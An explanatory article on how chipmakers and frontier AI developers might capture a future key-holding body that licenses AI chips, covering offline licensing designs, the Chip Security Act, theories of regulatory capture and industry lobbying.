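# Capture of AI chip key-holding bodies by chipmakers and frontier developers

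## What is a key-holding body for AI chips, and does one exist?

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, of which Nvidia is the best-known designer. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, but smugglers still get some past the rules. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that would work at full capacity only while they hold a licence key, which is a signed digital permission that expires. A key-holding body is the organisation that would control the secret numbers used to sign these licences and decide who gets one.

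A key-holding body for AI chips could be a national agency, an international organisation or a consortium that includes firms. In any of these forms, it could stop a company's computers by declining to renew their licences. That power would give chipmakers and frontier developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable models) a strong reason to influence it. Scholars use the term regulatory capture when an industry repeatedly steers its regulator's decisions away from the public interest. No key-holding body for AI chips exists as of December 2026, but some of the parts a government could use to build one do, and Nvidia controls those parts for its own chips.

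### How offline licensing works

The most detailed proposals are called offline licensing, because the chip checks a renewable licence itself, without a constant connection to the issuer. Two reports from January 2024 set out the idea, one from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed that every high-performance data-centre AI chip carry a security module, a hardened component that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware) was valid and up to date. The module could also require a current licence. CNAS compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build it.

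Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simpler version that a firmware update could deliver, even to chips that customers already own. The chip must reject firmware without the maker's signature, block downgrades to older firmware, and have a small memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. From Nvidia's public documentation, Petrie inferred that the H100, a widely used AI chip, has all three features, though he could not tell how much space was left in its protected memory.

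A licence in this design is a small file containing the chip's identification number, the licence's own serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal timer. The issuer signs the file with a private key, a number it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which it uses to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the file since. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an owner who extracts it from the chip cannot use it to forge a licence.

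A chip in a data centre abroad might start the month with four licences in its memory. Each allows 10¹⁵ cycles, the figure in Petrie's sample licence. If the chip runs continuously at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, a licence lasts about 6.8 days.

On the first of the month the chip starts up and verifies its firmware. It then opens a licence and checks that the chip number matches its own, that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is valid under the issuer's public key. The chip records the serial number so that nobody can use the same licence twice, adds the allowance to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down with every cycle. On the evening of the seventh it reaches zero, and the chip loads the second licence.

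Ten days into the month, the owner switches the chip off for maintenance. The design cannot securely save a partly used licence through a shutdown, so the remaining 3.6 days of the second licence are lost. The chip restarts on its third licence and a week later moves to its fourth, which will run out on the 24th. Around the 20th, the owner applies for more. The application gives the chip's number and any other details the issuer requires, such as the owner's identity, the chip's location and the purpose of the work. The issuer may also demand a device attestation, a signed report from the chip about itself, to show that the owner has used earlier licences and is not saving them up. If the issuer approves, it signs a fifth licence and the chip keeps working until the end of the month. If it refuses, the chip stops on the 24th, displays an error message requesting a licence, and does no computation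 until it receives one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that count operations or memory transfers. When a licence expires, the chip might drop to a reduced capacity, whereas Petrie's would halt.

Since the chip may have no connection to the issuer, the issuer cannot cancel a licence that the chip already holds. It can only stop granting new ones, and the chip keeps running until its existing licences run out. Shorter licences therefore let the issuer act faster. Weekly licences would let it stop a chip within days but require constant applications, while yearly ones would need far less paperwork but leave the issuer nearly powerless in an emergency. Hardware limits also favour longer licences. Petrie thought that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in the permanent memory best suited to recording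 used licences. If each licence used up one bit, a hundred bits would last less than two years with weekly licences.

An attacker with good equipment and physical access might defeat the scheme by tampering with the meter or disabling the halting mechanism. Petrie argues that such work is delicate and hard to repeat across thousands of chips, as a serious smuggler would need to do.

### The licence-signing key and the firmware-signing key

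A signing key is a secret number used to sign licences or approve chip firmware, and different organisations can hold the keys for each use. In offline licensing, the issuer would hold the licence-signing key. The chipmaker holds the firmware-signing key today. For example, an H100 authenticates its firmware before it will start.

The firmware-signing key is more powerful than the licence-signing key because of the order of the checks. The chip first confirms that its firmware bears the chipmaker's signature, and that firmware then checks the licence. In Petrie's design, the firmware file contains the licence issuer's public key, and the chipmaker's signature prevents anyone else from altering it. Whoever holds the firmware-signing key could release a version with a different public key, a meter that never counts down, or no licence check at all, and every chip would accept it as genuine.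 The holder of the licence-signing key can withhold licences from a chip but cannot change what the chip does with them.

The issuer might not even notice altered firmware. The obvious way to detect it is device attestation, but Petrie notes that the chipmaker keeps track of each device's public key, which is needed to verify an attestation. An issuer that relied on those records would depend on the chipmaker's help to check its firmware. CNAS's separate security module would have the same weakness if it accepted updates signed only by the chipmaker.

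Petrie treats all this as a security problem, in which a thief steals the key or an employee of the chipmaker plants a back door. A chipmaker could weaken the scheme without either, by shipping careless firmware and fixing it slowly, because a single flawed release stays usable on any chip until its owner installs a later one and blocks the old one. He recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the chipmakers review the design, arguing that the makers would want it cheap and unobtrusive for their customers. A deliberate bypass would be riskier for the firm than carelessness, since altered firmware has to run on customers' machines, where outsiders may examine it.

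### The life cycle of a key

A key-holding body's work has six stages. A firm could try to influence the body at any of them, and the chipmaker is already much more involved in some than in others. The right-hand column follows Petrie's design.

| Stage | What the body does | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the key | Creates the private key and gets the matching public key into the chips | The regulator holds the private key; the chipmaker builds the public key into its firmware |
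| Write the rules | Settles who qualifies, how large an allowance is and what applicants must disclose | The regulator, which Petrie leaves unnamed |
| Decide on an application | Judges whether this owner may run these chips | The regulator, on information that comes straight from the chip owner |
| Sign | Produces the licence with the private key | The regulator, or several regulators together; the chipmaker's servers may deliver the result |
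| Renew or revoke | Issues the next licence or lets the chip run out | The regulator |
| Audit | Confirms that chips are where their owners claim, that nobody has tampered with them and that licences are in use | The regulator's inspectors, with attestations that rest on the chipmaker's records |

Security engineers worry most about the signing stage, since a leaked private key would let anyone create valid licences. Signing also involves the least judgement of any stage. An organisation could guard its key perfectly and still sign whatever a committee too friendly with the applicants had approved, or apply rules that the applicants had drafted. The technical proposals offer far more help with protecting the key than with protecting the decisions about what to sign.

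### Four possible holders

The simplest holder is the chipmaker, which has the engineers, the servers and a working firmware-signing key. CNAS mentioned this option before any other, describing a licence key from the manufacturer "(or a regulator)". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, proposes that chips need periodic authorisation from the "compute provider", which could mean a chipmaker or a cloud company. The authorisation would supplement the work of export enforcement officers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also allows for licences based on a company's own policy, which makes sense when the owner wants stolen chips to stop working.

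Petrie thought the chipmaker should probably not decide on licences because of the conflict of interest. His example is that a firm might avoid refusals for fear of bad publicity, but the larger conflict is that it would be refusing its own customers. Petrie would limit the chipmaker to delivering licences that someone else had approved.

In most of this work, the key holder would be a national agency. In the United States, BIS would be the natural candidate because it already decides on export licences. Petrie designed his scheme to support BIS's export controls but did not specify the licensing organisation. CNAS expected the first use to be in exports to places with a high risk of diversion, where firmware would tie a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence. It also recommended that the Commerce Department reward chip firms for the research with commitments on future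 access to export markets, possibly including easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China. That would motivate the firms, but the department would be bargaining with Nvidia over sales while judging whether Nvidia's mechanism was good enough.

The case for a body of several governments is less developed. Petrie suggested that a licence might need signatures from more than one regulator, or from a fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds. He wanted to limit the damage from a leaked key, and noted that the choice also depends on which organisations regulate chips. CNAS saw on-chip mechanisms as a way to enforce future international agreements, and pointed out that few countries would need to coordinate because only a few allied countries supply the most advanced chips. It did not design a joint issuer.

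The idea of a consortium in which firms and governments hold keys together is even less developed. Petrie's shared signatures would work the same way mathematically if some of the signers were companies, but he had regulators in mind. The closest proposal in CNAS's report is a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, with a technical panel from industry and academia to help direct the standards. The panel would hold no keys but would influence what the keys could do. A mixed consortium deserves attention mainly because industries have chosen that form for other kinds of keys.

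### What exists in December 2026

The closest working system to a key-holding body is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and runs. It lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips in customers' data centres, but it does not handle licences. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress that week to explain how the company's chips had reached China. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be.

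The pressure to comply is commercial, since partners must join Fleet Intelligence to keep their official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no other penalties for customers who fail to comply. Fleet Intelligence does part of one of the six stages, the audit. Nvidia decides which customers must take part and runs the tool the government's auditors would rely on.

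Congress is considering its own requirement, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 and cleared committee by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Representative Huizenga then proposed adding a version to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). His text would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported data-centre AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism", meaning some reliable way to verify that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

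The term is broad. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection at the customer's site. It could be a location check, in which a chip answers a server at a known place and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The chip industry's trade association disputes that such requirements are feasible. The mechanism could also be a periodic attestation by a company headquartered in the United States that all the chips are accounted for, provided that the company keeps them under its own secure control. An American cloud firm with data centres abroad could therefore vouch for its own chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, fairly points out that the word "periodic" in the committee's version does not require inspectors to arrive unannounced, and that an owner with notice can move the evidence.

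The duty loosened slightly between versions. The committee's March text, as Rehman quotes it, obliged Commerce to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text obliges it to do so to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will have sent to Congress. Commerce could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress and a quantitative justification, if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

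Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to issue operating licences. Nor does it direct Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a lock that works by location), to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It does not ban these measures, and another clause preserves any enforcement authority Commerce has under existing export law. The Act would affect frontier developers only through chips they use abroad.

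The Act is not yet law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran. Negotiators then began reconciling the two. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the Chip Security Act the last approval it needed to join the final package, and that the accompanying bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final bill or voted on it, but her sources expected the text as soon as that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

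Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who once designed chips, is the only member of Congress who has publicly promised to go further. In 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent those without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Late in 2026, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year. Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Someone would have to issue those licences, but Infobae's account of the plan does not specify an issuer.

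## What counts as capture, and how could anyone tell?

Any organisation that issues chip licences will sometimes make decisions that please Nvidia or OpenAI, and critics will call some of those decisions capture. The critics may be right, but a regulator can also help a firm by mistake, or because helping it serves the public. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how an industry gains influence over its regulator.

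### How an industry gains influence

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* against the belief that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures. He wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its ...". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat it as the source of the idea.

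In Stigler's theory, firms give politicians votes and money in return for rules that do what the firms cannot do themselves, such as keep competitors out of a market. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise to get such a rule, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not organise to stop it. Stigler's examples were occupational licensing and state limits on truck weights. Applied to AI chips, the theory predicts that large firms would welcome a licensing scheme that smaller rivals struggled to satisfy.

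Sam Peltzman put the theory into mathematics in 1976 and made it less absolute. His regulator sets a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π). Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and grows with the industry's profit, π. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from producers, or M_π · dπ/dp = −M_p. That price is normally above the competitive level but below the monopoly price, so the industry gets only part of what it wants. A chip licensing body might strike a similar balance if every approved sale pleased Nvidia and every smuggled shipment angered Congress. It could refuse some of Nvidia's customers and still approve more sales than the public interest justified.

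In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled government as several bodies with different interests. Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) describes this kind of model as a three-tier hierarchy, usually a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs and the legislature does not, but the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature pays the firm less, so the firm will reward the agency for silence, up to the amount the firm would lose. The legislature can respond by paying the agency more for a report than the firm can offer for silence, or by writing rules under which less money depends on the report. In a key-holding body, the hidden fact might be an inspector's discovery that a data centre cannot account for all its chips.

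In each of these theories somebody gains from a bargain. The law professor James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), that an industry can get the same results without a bargain. Before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, he wrote, banks won over American regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists his three channels: regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. An engineer at a key-holding body who had trained with Nvidia's engineers, admired their work and met them every week might sincerely come to see short licences as pointless bureaucracy.

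### An official's choice, in invented numbers

The hidden-report problem comes down to one comparison. Suppose an inspector finds that a cloud company is missing some chips. The company gains S if he says nothing, and a share k of that value reaches him, perhaps as cash or as a well-paid job later. There is a chance p that somebody finds out, in which case he loses L in salary, pension and fines. If he cares only about money, he stays silent when

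kS > pL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that S is $10 million, k is 0.2, p is 0.1 and L is $5 million. Silence is worth $2 million to the inspector and costs him an expected $500,000, so he goes along with the company. To deter him through detection alone, the body would have to raise p to at least 0.4. If p stayed at 0.1, L would have to rise to $20 million, far more than most officials have to lose.

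Reducing the stake also works, so the length of a licence matters for a second reason. If the inspector's report affects only one week's licence instead of a year's, S falls to about $192,000 and his share to about $38,000, well below the expected loss of $500,000. This assumes that each weekly silence still has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, which may be optimistic for smaller favours.

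The comparison fits bribery best. Moss and Carpenter, in the *Conclusion* to their book, suspect that illegal purchases of influence are the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign contributions or later jobs, are more typical. If the reward is legal, L may be close to zero, and an official motivated by money would go along even if k were tiny. Kwak's engineer makes no such calculation because he thinks he is right, so a higher chance of detection would not change his mind.

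### A demanding test

The evidence for capture is thinner than the theory. In a review, Dal Bó called the evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later thought this was still broadly true, though less so each year.

Carpenter and Moss put much of the blame on how scholars have looked for capture. Stigler advised researchers to find out who gains from a regulation and infer its real purpose from that. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. Historical evidence can also mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would grow more sympathetic to railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted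 his letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that "consistently or repeatedly" directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

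The hardest part of identifying capture in a chip licensing body may be defining the public interest. Carpenter and Moss ask for a "defeasible" definition, one specific enough for a critic to prove wrong. Kwak found this difficult in finance, where deregulation had plausible defenders at the time. He also warned that a bad result does not prove a bad decision, because policies are gambles. If licensed chips later turn up in a Chinese military laboratory, the body may still have been right to approve them on the information it had. A statute could help by ranking the body's aims, but it could also make capture harder to identify. For example, under the competitiveness waiver in Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, a decision that saved Nvidia a lot of money might follow the law faithfully.

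Identifying a shift in policy requires a baseline. An old agency's earlier practice could serve as one, but a new key-holding body would have no earlier practice. If firms influenced it from the beginning, their preferences would look like its normal practice. The best available baselines would be the statute and the recommendations of the body's own technical staff.

Famous cases of capture lack firm proof that the industry's action produced the policy. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry into the American airline business, probably comes closest to passing the test, but they find no firm proof even there. The Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 was long a textbook example of established stations shutting out rivals. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence for that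 account. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to Kwak's theory. A shared outlook counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to create it. The engineer who learned to think like Nvidia at university would not count as captured, even if he made the same decisions as an official whom Nvidia had cultivated for years. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases, because they think false accusations are more common. That is a reasonable standard for a historian, but a legislature designing a key-holding body need not wait for such proof before adding a safeguard. Carpenter and Moss expect policymakers to act on inconclusive data almost every time.

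### Weak and strong capture

Capture also varies in how much damage it does. Moss and Carpenter compare a regulation's net benefit, B − K − C, with η, the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. B is the regulation's benefits, K its ordinary costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak while B − K − C stays above η and strong once it falls below.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that chip licensing prevents $100 million of harm a year, costs $30 million to run and is worth having if it does any net good, so η is zero. If industry influence wastes $20 million of the benefit, the public still gains $50 million a year, and abolishing the scheme would lose that gain. If influence wastes $80 million, the public loses $10 million a year and would be better off without the scheme. Only strong capture therefore supports abolition, and Moss and Carpenter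 suspect that it is rare. The strength of capture depends on the net benefit rather than the amount of influence, so a body could serve the industry in most of its decisions and still be weakly captured, provided that the rest did enough good.

Abolishing the regulator is also a poor answer to strong corrosive capture, in which the industry has weakened enforcement, because it would give the industry what it wanted. Moss and Carpenter suggest replacing the regulator instead. They cite the US Interior Department's overhaul of its Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and France's replacement of its medicines agency after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

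A key-holding body would be harder to replace. In Petrie's design, chips would accept a new issuer's licences only after a firmware update signed by the chipmaker. If the government closed the old issuer without replacing it, chips would stop working as their licences ran out, unless the chipmaker released firmware without the licence check. To change issuers or keep the chips running without one, the government would need the cooperation of the chipmaker, the company most likely to have captured the old issuer.

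### Bribery, consultation and political control

Bribery can be a means of capture, but a single bribe for a licence is not enough, because Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated pattern. Capture also need not involve a crime, since an official could approve weak rules every year in the hope of a job without ever breaking the law.

Consultation is harder to separate from capture. A key-holding body would need Nvidia's engineers to tell it, for instance, whether a proposed meter would crash chips during a long training run. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. If a company points out a real error and the body corrects it, both the company and the public benefit. But companies often mix good advice with self-serving advice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues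 about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. Some of the information they gave was helpful, and some of it just suited the company.

Elected politicians may also push a regulator towards industry. If a president ordered the body to license chips for an ally as part of a trade deal, Nvidia would gain, but voters could hold the president responsible. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through elected channels is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency starts itself. Even at the Minerals Management Service, which many people regard as a model of capture, Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry and given it potentially incompatible aims.

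An industry can also capture a legislature, so elections do not settle the question completely. The trucking and occupational rules that Stigler studied came mostly from state legislatures. A key-holding body might apply its statute scrupulously and still serve the industry, if the industry had already got what it wanted when Congress wrote the law.

### What an outsider could measure

An outsider cannot see what a company has offered an official, but could examine the body's decisions if it published them. The simplest measure is how often the body refuses each firm. Suppose it turned down 2 per cent of applications from the largest cloud companies and 12 per cent from small ones. The gap might come from exclusionary capture, in which large firms use the rules to keep rivals out, or from small firms shipping to riskier places or filling in forms badly. Moss and Carpenter cite earlier research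 by Carpenter showing that large firms can have an advantage in regulation without capture. A fair comparison would match applications by destination, number of chips and purpose, but would still miss firms that never applied because they expected a refusal.

Time to revoke is a better guide to corrosive capture. With offline licences, this is the number of days between the body receiving credible evidence of diversion and refusing the next renewal. An outsider should record separately how long the chips then keep running, because that depends on the licence length the rules allow, and firms may have lobbied for long licences. If the body took four days to refuse renewal to a small reseller and four months to refuse it to a major Nvidia customer on similar evidence, it would need to explain the difference.

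An outsider could also compare a proposed rule with the final version and check which changes match the comments that firms submitted. Kwak's account of American banking shows how this comparison can miss influence. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules to free those banks from more state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The agency changed some details and kept the central policy. Counting the changes made after industry comment would have revealed little influence, although the proposal already favoured the banks when it was first published. A European think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a draft exists may be the most important. Outsiders would therefore need early drafts and records of meetings as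 well as the published comments.

None of these measures reveals intent. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the difficult part was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. An auditor can use unusual figures to choose which files to open, but the case for capture would depend on what those files contained.

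### Two studies of capture in AI policy

No one can take these measurements of a body that does not exist, so researchers studying AI have asked experts and read the news. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, universities and civil society. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They asked what regulation should achieve, what companies wanted and how companies pursued it, and sorted the answers by type of influence.

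Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost billions of dollars. This fits Moss and Carpenter's view that industries now more often try to weaken regulation than to use it against rivals.

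The interviews also show that the public interest is hard to define. The experts named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and the other goals ranged from innovation and competitiveness to privacy and community empowerment. A key-holding body that slowed a company's training run might serve some of these goals at the expense of others.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they excluded cases in which industry influence might benefit the public. They counted the interviews in which a method came up, not how often companies use it or how well it works. None of the interviewees thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies at the time, but there was little to shape in early 2024, when no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

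*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying to "ethics washing", and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built, and 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act.

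The choice of articles had a large effect. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own set and 3 per cent of the Reuters set. The revolving door, meaning movement of staff between government and industry, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. These figures don't measure how common either practice is, since lobbying that no journalist reports would not appear. The labels also depended on judgement. Two people read each article, and on the first pass they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which does not show whether another team would have chosen the same labels.

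Birhane and colleagues also define mechanisms more broadly than Carpenter and Moss would. Disregard for existing laws was one of the most common, appearing in 17 per cent of the articles. But a company's breach of copyright law is evidence of capture only if the company's influence explains why nobody enforces that law. Birhane and colleagues say that their work does not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. Their conclusion that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" therefore goes further than their method allows.

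Carpenter and Moss's test requires comparing a policy with what the government would have done without pressure from industry, and neither study does this. They are more useful for suggesting where to look for capture. For a key-holding body, agenda-setting might mean a chipmaker persuading officials that a location check was enough and that expiring licences were unnecessary. An investigator looking for this would start with the meetings held before anyone drafted the rules.

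## What would chipmakers and frontier developers want from the keys?

A chipmaker sells AI chips and a frontier developer uses them, so they would want different things from whoever controls the licences. Each refusal could cost Nvidia a sale, so it would want many approvals and quick decisions. It would also want a technical standard that its own chips met and those of AMD, its closest American rival, did not. That standard would not help it against Huawei, a Chinese chip designer whose chips would need no American licence. Nvidia would therefore probably prefer to have no licensing scheme, and its second choice would be one that handicapped AMD.

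OpenAI and Anthropic would care most about certainty, because training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Strict rules would trouble them less if the burden fell mainly on competitors. Developers rent many of their chips, so a cloud company would often apply for keys on their behalf. Google both designs AI chips and trains frontier models on them.

### Where each interest could act

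The table shows what each group might want at the six stages of a key's life. Capture is corrosive when it weakens enforcement and exclusionary when it keeps rivals out.

| Stage | What a chipmaker might seek | What a frontier developer might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the key | A key format that only its own chips support (exclusionary) | A backup issuer, in case the main one fails (neither) |
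| Write the rules | Long licences and large allowances (corrosive); a security standard copied from its own hardware (exclusionary) | Exemptions for "trusted" operators (corrosive); paperwork that start-ups cannot afford (exclusionary) |
| Decide on an application | Approval by default after a short deadline (corrosive) | Priority for its own applications and long reviews for others (exclusionary) |
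| Sign | Control of the servers that deliver licences, including those for rival chips (exclusionary) | A guaranteed signing time (neither) |
| Renew or revoke | Grace periods for large customers under investigation (corrosive) | Automatic renewal for itself (corrosive); quick refusals for rivals (exclusionary) |
| Audit | Use of its own tools and records (corrosive) | The right to vouch for its own chips (corrosive) |

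Some of these requests would have good reasons. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run on 50,000 chips. With weekly licences, it would need 13 for each chip, or 650,000 in all, and a late batch could stall the run. A single 90-day licence would solve the problem, but the issuer would give up its power to stop the run. Other large customers could then ask for the same terms.

A rule that excluded smaller companies could look just as reasonable, because it would apply to every company equally. Requiring 500 hours of documentation would barely affect OpenAI, but it might occupy a start-up's only compliance officer for three months.

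### What the companies have said

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips. The company argued that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers a single point to attack, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. That chip encrypted messages but gave the government access through key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

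The Clipper comparison only partly fits offline licensing. Clipper's escrowed keys could unlock private communications, whereas a licence-signing key would reveal nothing about a customer's work. Nvidia also objected to disabling chips without the user's knowledge, but customers would know in advance when a licence expires. Nvidia's objection about single points of failure is stronger, because honest customers' chips would stop working if the issuer went offline for long enough. Nvidia's own firmware-signing key already carries a similar risk.

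The industry has also opposed location checks, which need neither a back door nor a kill switch. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, and the technology lobby group TechNet asked a House committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes Nvidia's resistance to a fear that foreign customers would lose trust in its chips and buy elsewhere. Cost is a weaker explanation. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

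In March 2026 the association called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is one supporter's memory of private talks. If he is right, Nvidia knew that its trade association's public doubts were overstated, and an official without Foster's technical background might have believed them.

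Nvidia changed its public position in November 2026. It first required its official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking tool. Partners get preferential access to chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), so Nvidia was using its control over supply to enforce a security rule. On 30 November, it extended the requirement beyond the region and expressed confidence in Congress to limit which chips, and how many, could go to "countries of concern". A Reuters explainer, published in The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, called this a "notable shift".

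The new position still leaves Nvidia with a good deal of control. Infobae reported that the tool does not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government by default, and a spokesman had earlier said that regulators who wanted data would ask users directly. With Nvidia's chief executive about to testify, a voluntary programme might also persuade some lawmakers that a stricter one is unnecessary.

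OpenAI and Anthropic have been more supportive of export controls. In April 2025 Anthropic backed limits on chip exports and asked for more money to enforce them, and Nvidia dismissed its account of smuggling as "tall tales". A month earlier, OpenAI had advised the White House to keep advanced chips from China while making it easier for allied countries to buy American technology. Both companies may be sincere, and these policies would also slow their Chinese competitors.

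OpenAI proposed in 2024 that AI chips should be able to prove their identity cryptographically, so that only authorised chips could decrypt a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). That scheme uses some of the same technology as offline licensing, but the developer would decide which chips to authorise. A developer could therefore support secure chips without supporting a government's power to switch them off.

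### Lobbying and donations

Nvidia spent $1.9 million on its own lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. That was about 55 per cent of the $3.46 million Legis1 counted for 2025, which seems to cover only the first nine months. The 2025 figure was nearly two thirds of the $5.31 million the company had spent since 2015. Nvidia was lobbying on the Chip Security Act and the annual defence bill, among others. These figures exclude the outside firms it also hired.

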